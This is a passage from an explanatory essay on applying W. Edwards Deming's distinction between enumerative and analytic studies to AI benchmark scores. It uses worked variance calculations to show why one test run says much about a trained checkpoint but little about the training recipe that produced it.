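# Deming's enumerative and analytic studies applied to AI benchmarks: what a test-set score says about the training process

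## Two questions a benchmark score can be asked to answer

From the early 1940s, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished two kinds of statistical study. An enumerative study describes a definite set of things so that somebody can act on those same things, as when a merchant samples a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. An analytic study examines some things in order to act on the process that produced them, as when a grower compares two varieties of wheat to decide which to sow next year. The distinction matters for AI because developers report much of their progress as scores on standard tests called benchmarks. A benchmark score measures how one trained model did on one fixed list of questions, but people often use it to judge the method that trained the model.

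Suppose a company tests two trained models on the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 790 right (79 per cent) and model B gets 760 (76 per cent). The manager of the customer help desk must choose one of the two models to put into service, and so needs to know about A and B themselves. The head of the training team must decide whether to train next year's model with the method that produced A or the one that produced B. That decision concerns models that nobody has built yet, and A and B matter to it only as examples of what each method produces.

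Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) gives an example of the same ambiguity. A blanket is labelled "50 per cent wool", and the buyer can't tell whether that blanket is half wool or a month's output of blankets averages half wool.

### How a model comes to have a score

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers, often many billions. A training program sets these weights, starting from random values. It repeatedly takes a batch of training data, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many such steps the model predicts text well, and further stages train it to follow instructions or work through problems.

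The recipe is this whole procedure: the data, the architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the weights), settings such as the size of each nudge, and the order of the stages. A run is one execution of a recipe. The training program saves the weights at the end of a run, and usually at points along the way, and each saved set of weights is a checkpoint. Models A and B are checkpoints. A checkpoint stays the same until somebody trains it further. Because a recipe can't answer questions, a benchmark tests a checkpoint, which is also what a company deploys.

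Two runs of the same recipe end in different checkpoints because the recipe leaves some choices to chance, including the starting weights and the order of the training data. A random-number generator makes these choices from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same order. A new seed changes the first update to the weights, and each later update builds on the previous one, so the difference carries through the rest of the run. Checkpoints from different seeds may be of similar quality, but they will have different weights and will probably miss different questions. Even two runs with the same seed can diverge, because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Run-to-run variation is the amount by which the scores of checkpoints from the same recipe differ.

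A benchmark consists of a test set, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks called items, and a rule for marking the answers. Developers try to keep the test set apart from the training data, and *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) gives the usual reason. A model can fit accidental features of its training examples, which makes its error on them lower than its error on new cases. Its error on fresh data gives a valid estimate of how it will do on new cases, provided that no information from the test has leaked into training. This is a sound reason for having a test set, but it concerns only the trained model and gives no reason to expect the same score from the next checkpoint that the recipe produces.

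### Deming's definitions and his test

Deming's 1975 article starts with the frame, which he described as "an aggregate of identifiable tangible physical units". An investigator may select and examine any or all of these units. A frame can be a list of people, a set of areas on a map or a batch of manufactured parts.

An enumerative study is done to guide action on the material in the frame. It aims to find out how many units belong to some category, not why they belong there. Deming's prime example was the census that allots seats in the US Congress, because an area's representation depends on how many people live there, whatever their reasons. In the ore example, a buyer has samples assayed, estimates what the shipload is worth and makes an offer. If the ore comes from abroad, the customs office calculates the duty from the same samples. The buyer may pay too much, or the seller may accept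 too little. The parties can decide how large an error they could tolerate (Deming suggested $500) and plan the sampling accordingly.

An analytic study is used to decide how to act on the process, or "cause-system", that produced the frame, with the aim of improving future results. Deming's examples include tests of wheat varieties, drugs, machines and ways of advertising a product. After a trial of two wheats, the harvested grain itself is no longer of interest. A grower may later regret switching from variety A to B, or regret staying with A, and Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of making the wrong choice. In a footnote, he mentioned that S. Koller, a colleague at the University of Mainz, had suggested the plainer names "descriptive" and "comparative" for enumerative and analytic studies, but he kept his own terms.

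To tell the two apart, Deming proposed imagining a complete examination of the frame. Assaying all of the ore would settle what the shipload is worth, within the limits of the assay method, but weighing every grain from every trial plot would not settle what to sow next year.

People who run benchmarks usually examine every unit, and Checkpoint A answered all 1,000 items. Nobody drew a sample from the test set, so the statement "A got 79 per cent of this test set right" has no sampling error. Deming's encyclopedia article *Sample Surveys* (1968) calls such a result the equal complete coverage of a frame, meaning the result of examining all the units with the same methods and care as in a sample. Different wording in the instructions or a stricter marking rule might still change the figure, and a model that chooses its words partly at random may miss an item that it got right on an earlier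 run.

The training head is in a different position, because each recipe produces checkpoints and the company has tested only one from each of the two recipes. Testing on another 10,000 items would tell the company more about those two checkpoints but would not add any checkpoints to the sample.

### From the census to the bolt machine

Deming came to the distinction through census work. In *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, Deming and Stephan (1941) agreed that a census must be complete when it serves as the legally required count of the population on a given date. They added that a census is only a sample when it is used for scientific generalisation or for deciding what to do, because its data describe the past and the inferences concern the future.

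Deming had already made the point more broadly in a November 1940 lecture at the National Bureau of Standards, published as *Some thoughts on statistical inference* (1941). He argued that a manufacturer who tests all of last month's output still has only a sample of what the same machines would have produced under the same conditions. Likewise, a perfect census describes one of many populations that the same social and economic causes might have produced. He made an exception for plain inventories, such as a count for taxation.

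The lecture also describes a classroom quiz, which is similar to a benchmark. A teacher gives the quiz to find out whether certain pupils can go on to more advanced work or hold a job. Deming said a scientifically minded teacher also uses the marks to see how well the lessons went and to change the teaching for later classes. The help-desk manager's use of a score is like judging the pupils, while the training head's is like judging the teaching. But the teacher has more evidence than the training head, because a whole class took the lessons and each training recipe has produced only one tested model.

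Deming's *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference* (1942) labels the two problems type A and type B. A type A problem requires predicting future measurements of a product that already exists. In a type B problem, nobody can measure the product yet and perhaps nobody has made it, so the evidence has to come from other products of the same or similar processes. Deming classified the achievement of quality control in industry as type B.

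Deming's example of a bolt machine dates from the same year. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, retell it with a box of 100 bolts. The machine's owner may ask how many bolts in this box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. The number of defective bolts in the box is fixed, though unknown, so the first question doesn't involve probability. The second question makes sense only if chance affects each bolt the machine makes. Puts and colleagues, who work at the Dutch and Spanish statistical offices, use the example to sort the errors that machine learning brings into official statistics. They treat the production of official figures as a question about the box and leave questions about the machine mainly to those who analyse the figures afterwards.

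Deming set the bolt problem as an exercise in his textbook *Some Theory of Sampling* (1950), which also introduced the terms "enumerative" and "analytic". His 1953 article, *On the Distinction Between Enumerative and Analytic Surveys*, describes what goes wrong when people confuse the two uses of data. According to the Deming Cooperative, it also covers the sampling variances for each use and the inspection of goods by sample. Champ and Sills (2022), in *Process, Population, and Sample*, quote a passage from the article in which Deming wrote that even a complete count has a sampling error when used for analytic purposes, about a quarter as great as that of a 6 per cent sample.

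The textbook formulas reproduce his figure. Let $p$ be the share of units with some property, and let an investigator draw $n$ units at random from a frame of $N$. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated share, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

when the question concerns the frame, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

when it concerns the process behind the frame. With a complete count $n$ equals $N$, and the first expression falls to zero. The second falls only to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Compared with a sample of $0.06N$ units, that is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{0.06}$, or about 0.245. Deming drew a practical warning from this. Small numbers in a census table are unreliable for analytic use, even when the enumerators missed nobody.

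Later writers have defined the distinction differently. Champ and Sills equate analytic methods with estimation, because the investigator estimates a fixed property of the process, and enumerative methods with prediction, because the process could have generated a different box. This usage can confuse readers of Deming, who in 1941 called every interpretation of data a prediction. *Statistics and Reality* (Kerridge and Kerridge, 1998) departs further from Deming by basing the distinction on how exact the reasoning is, not on the action to follow. Its example is Deming's well-known demonstration with a box of 4,000 beads, 800 of them red. A paddle with 50 holes should scoop up 10 red beads on average, but Deming's own records show averages of 9.2 to 9.6 with one set of beads and 11.3 with another set and paddle, too far from 10 for chance to explain. Kerridge and Kerridge call estimating the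 share of red beads an enumerative problem when the sample is drawn with random-number tables and an analytic one when it is drawn with a paddle.

Deming's own criterion suits benchmarks better because it separates two readers who have the same data and differ only in what they intend to do. The bead experiment is still a warning for the help-desk manager, because the usual calculation about the next scoop was wrong even though the box and its contents were on the table.

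### Statistical control and judgement samples

The process formula above treats each unit as a fresh random draw from one unchanging source, an assumption the beads failed to meet. A process whose results behave that way is in a state of statistical control. In 1941, Deming compared it to drawing numbered chips blindfolded from a bowl, where the chips are physically alike and each is put back and stirred in thoroughly before the next draw. When a process is in control, past results support valid limits for the next hundred or thousand results. Until somebody has shown that a process is in control, he wrote, pure distribution theory by itself is "nigh helpless". He used a criterion from the quality-control pioneer Walter Shewhart that required at least 100 readings, whereas one run of a recipe supplies a single reading.

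Random selection from a frame serves the same purpose as stirring the bowl. In a probability sample, every unit has a known chance of selection. In his 1968 article, Deming contrasts this with a shopper who judges a container of apples by its top layer, which works if somebody has mixed the apples but fails if the grocer has put the best ones on top. A judgement sample consists of units chosen by expertise or convenience, with no known probabilities. Deming thought that, in an enumerative study, such a sample is worth no more than the reputation of the person who signs the report. He viewed judgement samples much more favourably in analytic studies. Much scientific knowledge came from experiments at agricultural stations and hospitals, which are places of convenience.

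Benchmark items are often a judgement sample too, since experts write them or pick them from existing exams and problem collections. Whether these items represent a wider set of questions is a separate problem. Developers also choose which checkpoint to publish.

### Four claims from one score

A claim based on a benchmark score can cover only the items on the test or extend to tasks that nobody has set yet. It can also cover only the checkpoint that took the test or extend to checkpoints from future runs. *New Report* (2026), by statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction about items. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it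 must account for the choice of items, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The 3-point gap between A and B could be a difference of that kind.

NIST's two measures both describe a given model. Adding the recipe gives four kinds of claim.

| | This checkpoint | Future runs of its recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **These items** | "Checkpoint A got 790 of these 1,000 items right, and B got 760." | "New runs of A's recipe will on average beat new runs of B's recipe on these 1,000 items." |
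| **Future tasks** | "Checkpoint A will answer more of our customers' questions correctly than B will." | "Next year's model will serve our customers better if we train it with A's recipe." |

The test establishes only the claim at the top left. Moving down the table adds item-sampling error, which is how much a checkpoint's score would change if the test had used other items of the same kind. It also adds any difference in kind between test items and real work. Moving right adds run-to-run variation. A researcher who announces that one training method beats another on a named benchmark is usually making the top-right claim. The training head needs the bottom-right claim, which is subject to all three sources of doubt.

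The help-desk manager's claim, at the bottom left, is a mixed case. Like the purchase of the ore, the decision concerns something that already exists, since the checkpoint's weights are fixed. But the manager is choosing the checkpoint for how it will answer questions that customers have not yet asked. This is Deming's type A problem, a prediction about future measurements of an existing product.

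In his 1941 lecture, Deming described how the National Bureau of Standards handled the same situation with electrical resistors. In a report, the Bureau recorded how a resistor had behaved in the laboratory, but in a certificate it took the risk of predicting how the resistor would behave after going back to its owner. In his example, the certificate allowed a margin 50 times as wide as the scatter in the Bureau's repeated measurements. The staff had not tested how that resistor would change with time and relied instead on many years' experience with similar ones.

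"A got 79 per cent" is a report in this sense, and "A will do better on our help desk" is a certificate. The manager can gather some evidence for the certificate fairly cheaply by trying both checkpoints on a random sample of last month's customer questions, though next month's customers may ask about other things. The training head can use the same questions, but getting a second checkpoint from either recipe means paying for another training run.

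## Theory: what one run can show about its recipe

The head of training has one checkpoint from each recipe and must choose a recipe for next year. Deming's work gives two reasons why the scores alone cannot settle the choice. Chance affects every training run, and the company would have to train more models to find out by how much. Next year's conditions will also differ from this year's, and no test the company runs today can measure the effect of that change.

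### Deming's argument

Deming's argument starts from a point he and Stephan made, that even a complete census is only a sample. Similarly, a company that has run a recipe once has examined all of its output, but that output is one checkpoint.

Deming (1975), in *The Logic of Evaluation*, repeated that the correction for a complete count does not apply in an analytic study. The variance of an average is then proportional to $1/n$, however much of the frame the investigators examine. The company has $n=1$ for each recipe, so it cannot reduce the run-to-run variance by averaging.

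Deming also held that a calculated probability is only a prediction of what investigators would find if they drew more random samples from the same frame and tested them in the same way under the same conditions. He wrote that statistical inference does not extend beyond the frame and those conditions.

A trial at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, may show that one wheat yields far more than another in that soil and that year's weather. But a farmer in Illinois has different soil and weather, and Rothamsted itself will never have quite the same season again. In his other 1975 article, Deming quoted a letter from a large airline, which promised that nine new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" by the time they were in service. He asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. Similarly, next year's training run will probably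 use newer data, different hardware and a larger model, so a change to the recipe that helped this year may help less or even do harm.

Deming concluded that nobody can calculate the risk of choosing the wrong process. The ore buyer can calculate the risk of overpaying, because it follows from how the buyer took the samples. The grower's choice, however, will succeed or fail on wheat that has yet to grow. Deming also denied that a statistical test of two treatments has any "power", the probability of detecting a real difference, and acknowledged that this contradicted the textbooks.

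Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a result will hold beyond the conditions in which it was found. Deming had worked for a railway that carried iron ore pellets, and two years of tests showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. Statistical theory couldn't show that this would continue, but the railway's engineers and accountants were confident that it would, so they could use the result. Physics is the extreme case. As Deming remarked, Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration appears to hold in Liverpool, Tokyo and Chicago.

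Even if no calculation covers the whole risk, one that covers part of it may still be useful, and Deming made such calculations himself. In one of his examples, a governor puts 200 extra policemen on the highways, and serious accidents fall from 74 in one month to 63 in the next. Deming assumed that the accidents were independent, so that each monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. The square root of such a count has a variance of about 1/4, whatever the average number of accidents. The two square roots differ by 0.67, and the standard deviation of that difference is $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}$, or 0.71. A fall of this size could easily happen by chance, and Deming saw no statistical evidence that the policemen had any effect.

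The governor's claim was about a process, and Deming rejected it with a calculation based on one monthly reading before the change and one after. A partial calculation can therefore show that a claim is weak, even though it can't show that a choice is safe. Deming had to get the month-to-month variation from outside the data, because a single month on each side of the change gives no information about it, so he used the Poisson distribution.

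### What a large difference establishes

Deming conceded that an experiment run in one place, under one set of conditions, can still teach something. Suppose doctors in a single clinic randomly assign two treatments to their patients, and the results differ substantially. The doctors have learned that the treatments are materially different in some way, even if they never see such patients again. Deming's article on probability adds that they can calculate the chance of being wrong about this. They would need further experiments to conclude that patients elsewhere would show a similar difference.

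The concession is hard to apply to a benchmark with one run per recipe. In the clinic, many patients receive each treatment, so the doctors can see how much patients on the same treatment differ. In the training head's comparison, a recipe corresponds to a treatment and a run corresponds to a patient. Testing one checkpoint on 10,000 items is like taking 10,000 blood-pressure readings from one patient, which would give a very accurate figure for that patient but almost no information about how others respond to the drug.

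Deming told a story that fits this mistake, though he used it to make a different point. A researcher in animal husbandry measured 50,000 wool fibres and announced to Edward Bryant, a statistician at the University of Wyoming, that fibres from the left and right sides of sheep differ in diameter. Deming objected that no two such averages are ever exactly equal, so anyone who measures enough fibres will find a "significant" difference, however trivial. The 50,000 fibres would also be weak evidence about sheep in general if they came from only a few animals.

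If people who train models know from experience that reruns of a recipe seldom differ by more than a few points, a 30-point gap between A and B would still show that the recipes differ, at least for models of that size on those items. That conclusion depends on knowledge of other runs as well as on the two scores. Deming also wanted the subject expert to say in advance how large a difference would justify action. In his example, the manager of a large firm would change the size of a product only if the new size raised dollar sales by 15 per cent. The training head might likewise decide to change recipes only for a gain of at least 2 points.

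### Modelling the process as a population

Champ and Sills think statisticians can handle a process with ordinary methods if they define the population properly. They define it as everything the process has produced or could produce. Even tossing one coin has an uncountably infinite population in this sense, because the height, angle and force of the toss can vary continuously. They treat what other statisticians call a finite population as one sample from the process, and a census as an examination of that whole sample.

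On this view, Deming's two kinds of study differ little in practice. Champ and Sills derive one interval for the process average and another for the average of the units already made. For large samples the intervals have the same form, except that the width of the second is multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-n)/N}$, where $n$ is the number of units sampled and $N$ the number made. For a 6 per cent sample this factor is 0.97, so a researcher who confused the two questions would hardly notice the difference in width.

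One of Champ and Sills's examples closely resembles the case of a new recipe. Researchers want to compare two treatments that nobody is receiving yet, so both populations consist entirely of hypothetical patients. The first patients to receive a treatment are the only ones who have received it, so the researchers' sample is also a census. Similarly, a recipe that nobody has tried has only hypothetical checkpoints, and the first run's checkpoint is a census of the recipe's output so far. Champ and Sills would agree with Deming that this census is still a sample, in this case of one checkpoint.

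Their method doesn't yield an interval from that sample. Most of their formulas concern yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a carton of frozen orange juice leaks. For such an outcome, the proportion $p$ fixes the variance, which is $p(1-p)$. A recipe's mean benchmark score doesn't fix the variance across runs in this way. Two recipes could both average 79 per cent while one produces checkpoints that all score between 78 and 80 and the other produces checkpoints that range from 70 to 88. Telling these recipes apart requires several runs, or some knowledge of similar ones.

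Their derivation also assumes that the measurements are independent and come from one distribution. Puts and colleagues acknowledge that treating each bolt as another realisation of the same random variable is a modelling assumption. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) discusses generalising from data to a population. As its title suggests, an assumption about where data came from is a claim about the world and may be false. Walter Shewhart, whose idea of statistical control Deming adopted, was more sceptical. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, he remarked in 1944 that classical statistics begins by assuming that a statistical universe exists, whereas his own methods begin by assuming that none does.

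A wrong assumption of this kind can do more harm as the data grow. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review of the field, notes that estimates which depend wholly on a model of the population can perform poorly in large samples if the model is wrong. A larger sample reduces the chance error but not the error from the model. Survey statisticians can sharpen an estimate about a fixed population by using information about a second, related characteristic. Other researchers have built this technique into control charts, which factories use to monitor a changing process. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) objects that this combination requires very restrictive assumptions, which are implausible in a factory unless somebody monitors and controls the second characteristic too.

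Other statisticians have kept Deming's distinction while also teaching the formulas. Gerald Hahn and William Meeker made a case similar to Deming's in a 1993 paper on the assumptions behind statistical inference. Chapter 1 of the handbook *Statistical Intervals*, by Meeker, Hahn and Escobar, has separate sections on enumerative studies, analytic studies and the assumption of an infinite population.

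### Whether the distinction is sharp

Deming's test of a complete examination clearly separates the two purposes, but one set of data can serve both. Deming mentioned a study of a company's accounts receivable, which supplies a figure for this year's financial statement and may also help the company make fewer errors in future. A benchmark score likewise serves both purposes, one for the help-desk manager and the other for the training head.

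The uncertainty, however, varies by degree. Deming wrote in 1941 that, for generalisation and prediction, a sample differs from a complete count only in degree. Changed conditions are likewise almost no problem for Newton's law, a modest one for the railway's ore trains and a serious one for wheat moved from Rothamsted to Illinois.

Unusually, part of the uncertainty in model training meets the strictest requirements of sampling theory. Kerridge and Kerridge argue that a process behaves exactly as the mathematics predicts only if random-number tables govern it. Mechanical methods, such as stirring beads, always fall somewhat short. Much of the chance in a training run comes from a random-number generator, and the company can list the seeds that start it. If the seed is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. The company could draw 20 seeds at random from that list, run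 the recipe with each and treat the 20 checkpoints as a probability sample. Apart from small differences in how the processors round numbers, the company could then estimate the average score over all seeds with a calculable error, as the ore buyer does.

That estimate applies to a recipe whose data, code, hardware and model size stay fixed, and these will change by next year. Kerridge and Kerridge use the term "inference gap" for the difference between the conditions in which people collect data and those in which they use the results. Their example is an antibiotic that does best in a New York hospital in 1993 but may not be the best choice for a refugee camp in Zaire, where the bacteria and the storage are different. In their view, the uncertainty from this gap is usually about ten times as large as the sampling uncertainty, though it may be smaller in the physical sciences. They offer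 no measurements to support the factor of ten, and it could be quite different for AI training.

Sampling more seeds will not narrow the inference gap. Deming recommended comparing treatments under widely different conditions that an expert chooses, such as extremes of climate or disease severity. An average over the world's farmland would hide the soils in which one treatment is clearly better. For the training head, this would mean comparing the recipes at several model sizes and on several data mixtures.

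### The parts of a score

A simple model separates the chance in the runs from the chance in the choice of items. It treats the recipe as frozen and the items as random draws from an item population, an assumption that statisticians dispute for benchmarks. Let $Y_{ri}$ be 1 if the checkpoint from run $r$ gets item $i$ right, and 0 if it gets the item wrong. Then

$$Y_{ri}=\mu+a_r+b_i+c_{ri}.$$

- The recipe mean $\mu$ is the share of correct answers averaged over all runs of the recipe and all items in the population.
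- The run effect $a_r$ is how far the checkpoint from run $r$ stands above or below that mean over the whole item population.
- The item effect $b_i$ is how much easier or harder item $i$ is than the average item for checkpoints from this recipe.
- The interaction $c_{ri}$ is whatever remains. It is positive, for instance, when a generally weak checkpoint happens to get a hard item right.

The score of a single checkpoint on $n$ items is the average of its $n$ marks. Writing $\bar b$ and $\bar c_1$ for the averages of the item effects and interactions, the score from run 1 is

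$$\bar Y_1=\mu+a_1+\bar b+\bar c_1.$$

Let $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ be the variances of the run effects, item effects and interactions. If the company repeated everything with a new run and a new draw of items, the variance of the score would be

$$\sigma_a^2+\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

Adding items makes the second term smaller. The first term does not depend on $n$, because all the items go to the same checkpoint and share its run effect.

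Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of a score by resampling the items, a technique called the bootstrap. They draw $n$ marks at random from the $n$ they have, allowing repeats, and work out the average. Then they do this thousands of times and see how much the averages vary. With marks from one checkpoint, every one of these averages includes the same $\mu+a_1$. The variation between them depends only on how far each mark lies from the checkpoint's score:

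$$Y_{1i}-\bar Y_1=(b_i-\bar b)+(c_{1i}-\bar c_1).$$

The run effect has cancelled out. The bootstrap therefore estimates the item term of the variance and leaves out $\sigma_a^2$ entirely.

No analysis of one run's test answers can reveal how much a recipe's success rate varies between runs. One recipe might always produce checkpoints with a success rate of 79 per cent, while another produces checkpoints that average 75 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the second recipe's only run reached 79 per cent, the two checkpoints could get exactly the same questions right and wrong, and nobody could tell from even a million answers which recipe produced them.

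Champ and Sills discuss a coin that somebody has tossed but nobody has looked at. The uncertainty about heads or tails is the same as before the toss, although people sometimes say that probability no longer applies because the outcome is fixed. Similarly, training has fixed model A's run effect, but the benchmark shows only the sum of that effect and the recipe mean, so the head of training still doesn't know how much of A's 79 per cent was luck.

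Deming wrote that "extreme accuracy in an analytic study is wasted effort". He was discussing birth rates among women with schizophrenia before and after new drugs came into use. A precise figure for the change would not have shown whether the drugs caused it. The remark also applies to a company that spends its budget on more test items when it has only one run of each recipe.

### A 3-point gap on 10,000 items

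Suppose the company extends its test from 1,000 items to 10,000 and the percentages stay the same, so A gets 7,900 right and B gets 7,600. Each recipe has had one run, and each model always gives the same answer to the same item. The uncertainty in the 3-point gap depends on what claim the gap is used to support.

If the claim concerns these two checkpoints on these 10,000 items, the gap is exactly 3 points and has no margin of error.

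If the claim concerns the same two checkpoints on the item population, the item-sampling error matters. Treating the errors in the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79\times0.21}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.76\times0.24}{10{,}000}}=0.0059,$$

or 0.59 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 3 ± 1.2 points. A is almost certainly the better checkpoint for items of this kind.

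If the claim concerns the recipes, the calculation needs a figure for run-to-run variation. Assume that the company knows the run effects of each recipe to have a standard deviation of 2 points. Both runs contribute, so the variances add:

$$1.96\sqrt{2^2+2^2+0.59^2}=5.7.$$

The gap between the recipe means is therefore 3 ± 5.7 points, or anything from 2.7 points in B's favour to 8.7 points in A's. The same scores that clearly separate the checkpoints leave open which recipe is better. More items would hardly help:

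| Items in the test | 95% margin for the two checkpoints on the item population | 95% margin for the two frozen recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.7 points | ±6.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.2 points | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | ±5.5 points |

With five runs of each recipe on the 10,000 items, the run part of the variance falls from 8 to 1.6. The margin for the recipes then falls to about 2.7 points, even if the item part doesn't shrink.

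The ±1.2 for the checkpoints is usually too wide, because it ignores the fact that A and B answered the same items. An unusually easy set of items would raise both scores, and much of that shared effect disappears when the company subtracts one score from the other. To use the pairing, the company counts the $n_A$ items that only A got right and the $n_B$ items that only B got right. With the gap $d=(n_A-n_B)/n$ written as a proportion, the standard error is

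$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_A+n_B)/n-d^2}{n}}.$$

If the models' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 3,500 of the 10,000 items, and this formula would again give ±1.2 points. Models tend to get the same items wrong, so they may disagree on far fewer. If only A is right on 900 items and only B on 600, the margin falls to ±0.8 points. The smallest number of disagreements consistent with the scores is 300, with A right on all of them, which would give ±0.3 points.

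Pairing barely narrows the margin of error for the comparison of recipes, from 5.7 points to 5.6 with 1,500 disagreements. The two models are tested on the same items but have separate run effects, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove those effects.

### Borrowing a figure from earlier runs

The standard deviation of 2 points has to come from somewhere. Deming could take the variation in monthly accidents from the Poisson distribution, but the company will need evidence from other runs. Suppose it trained last year's recipe $k$ times with different seeds and tested every checkpoint on the same items. If the scores were $y_1,\dots,y_k$ with average $\bar y$, the usual estimate of the run-to-run variance is

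$$s^2=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{r=1}^{k}(y_r-\bar y)^2.$$

A few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If five runs yield $s=2$ points and the run effects follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation extends from 1.2 to 5.7 points. To allow for this, the company should replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the $t$ distribution for five runs. The margin for the recipes then grows from 5.7 points to about 8.

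Combining several sets of repeated runs gives a better estimate. If the company has run ten earlier recipes three times each, it can sum the squared deviations of each score from its recipe's average and divide by 20, since each recipe contributes two independent deviations. The multiplier falls to 2.09 and the margin to about 6 points. This assumes that run-to-run variation was similar in all ten recipes. The spread measured on a fixed test also includes the averaged interactions, which are also included in the item part of the variance. With 10,000 items, this double counting widens the margin only slightly.

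Statistics can't guarantee that the borrowed figure applies to recipes A and B. The National Bureau of Standards relied on its experience with similar resistors when it certified a new one, and the training head would likewise have to judge from experience whether the earlier recipes are similar enough. Researchers have measured run-to-run variation by training some recipes many times, but a figure from a small model may be badly wrong for a large one or for a different test.

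### Classifiers and learning algorithms

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates classifiers from learning algorithms, a distinction close to the one between checkpoints and recipes. A classifier is a function that assigns an example to one of several classes. A learning algorithm constructs a classifier from labelled examples. A company that sells an instrument for identifying blood cells wants the best classifier, because it will build that classifier into every instrument. A company that sells an email program with a junk-mail filter needs the best learning algorithm, because the program will keep learning from the messages each user marks as junk.

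Dietterich listed nine statistical questions about machine learning. Eight concern a single field of application and come from combining three choices: classifiers or algorithms, estimating accuracy or picking the better of two, and plentiful or scarce data. The ninth asks which of two algorithms will do better in fields where nobody has tried them. Dietterich thought this was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. It resembles Deming's problem of the farmer in Illinois.

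A good test for choosing between algorithms has to deal with four sources of random variation:

- The test examples may happen to favour one classifier, which is the item-sampling error.
- The training examples may happen to favour one algorithm. Even adding or removing a few examples can change some classifiers a great deal.
- The algorithm may have internal randomness, such as the random starting weights of a neural network.
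- Some test examples may have wrong labels. If the labels of a fixed fraction are wrong at random, no algorithm can achieve an error rate below that fraction.

A larger test set reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test examples. Dietterich wrote that to account for the choice of training examples and the algorithm's internal randomness, researchers must run the algorithm several times and measure how much the resulting classifiers differ. A recipe includes its data, so rerunning it with a new seed uses the same training examples and shows only the effect of internal randomness. If next year's model will be trained on newly collected data, the variation between seeds won't include the effect of that change.

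Dietterich described a design for use when data is plentiful, taken from DELVE, a project on evaluating learning methods. The DELVE team divides the data into one test set and several non-overlapping training sets, trains each algorithm on every training set, and tests all the resulting models on the same examples. An analysis of variance then includes terms for the algorithm, the training set and each test example. This design can estimate variation between training runs because it trains each algorithm more than once.

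When data are scarce, researchers can't set aside so many separate training sets. Dietterich compared five tests for that case, using simulations and then real learning algorithms. He measured how often each test indicated a difference between algorithms that were equally good on average. Two widely used tests did so too often in some situations, and he advised against ever using them. One compares two error rates as if they were independent proportions. The other applies a $t$ test to the results of several random splits into training and test data. That procedure runs each algorithm many times, but the runs aren't independent because the splits reuse the same examples.

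McNemar's test, which needs only one run of each algorithm, gave few false alarms. It looks at the items on which the two classifiers disagree. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ again count the items that only A or only B got right, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(|n_A-n_B|-1)^2}{n_A+n_B}.$$

When the two classifiers are equally accurate, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. With 900 items that only A got right and 600 that only B got right, it is 59.6, which is very strong evidence that the two checkpoints differ.

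Dietterich warned that the test doesn't measure variation from the choice of training data or from internal randomness, so researchers should use it to compare algorithms only if they believe both are small. He recommended it for algorithms that researchers can run only once. If they can run each algorithm ten times, he preferred a test that splits the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other, because it directly measures the variation due to the training data.

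The good record of McNemar's test in Dietterich's experiments therefore doesn't carry over to large benchmarks. The experiments used small data sets, where item-sampling error can easily be larger than the differences between runs. Suppose that two recipes are equally good, each with an average score near 77 per cent and a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, and that their checkpoints otherwise make unrelated errors. Ignoring the small correction of 1 in the formula, a test that should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would wrongly report a difference between the recipes in about 8 per cent of comparisons on 100 items, 28 per cent on 1,000 and 69 per cent on 10,000. In most of these cases the checkpoints really do differ, and the mistake is to attribute the difference to the recipes. Shared errors raise the rate further, to about 79 per cent if the checkpoints disagree on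 only 1,500 of the 10,000 items.

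## Does a test set supply a frame? Statistical models and rebuilt tests

The formulas for item-sampling error treat a benchmark's questions as random draws from a larger population. Deming would first have asked for the frame, the list from which the questions were drawn. A benchmark does contain a list of questions, but the head of training wants to know about the process that produces models.

### Items, answers and checkpoints

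A test of model A on 1,000 items involves three kinds of unit, and a different process produces each kind.

The test items form a frame in Deming's sense, but training didn't produce them. People wrote them or gathered them from existing sources, so the items themselves are evidence about how people write questions.

Model A's answers are products of the checkpoint. Nobody can list them all, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can answer the same item in countless ways. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) had four openly available models answer every item of four benchmarks 50 times. One benchmark was GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school arithmetic problems. The best pass by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 18.6 points higher on it than the worst, and the gap for the larger Llama 3.1 70B was 4.8 points. Each model was a single checkpoint, so none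 of this variation comes from differences between training runs.

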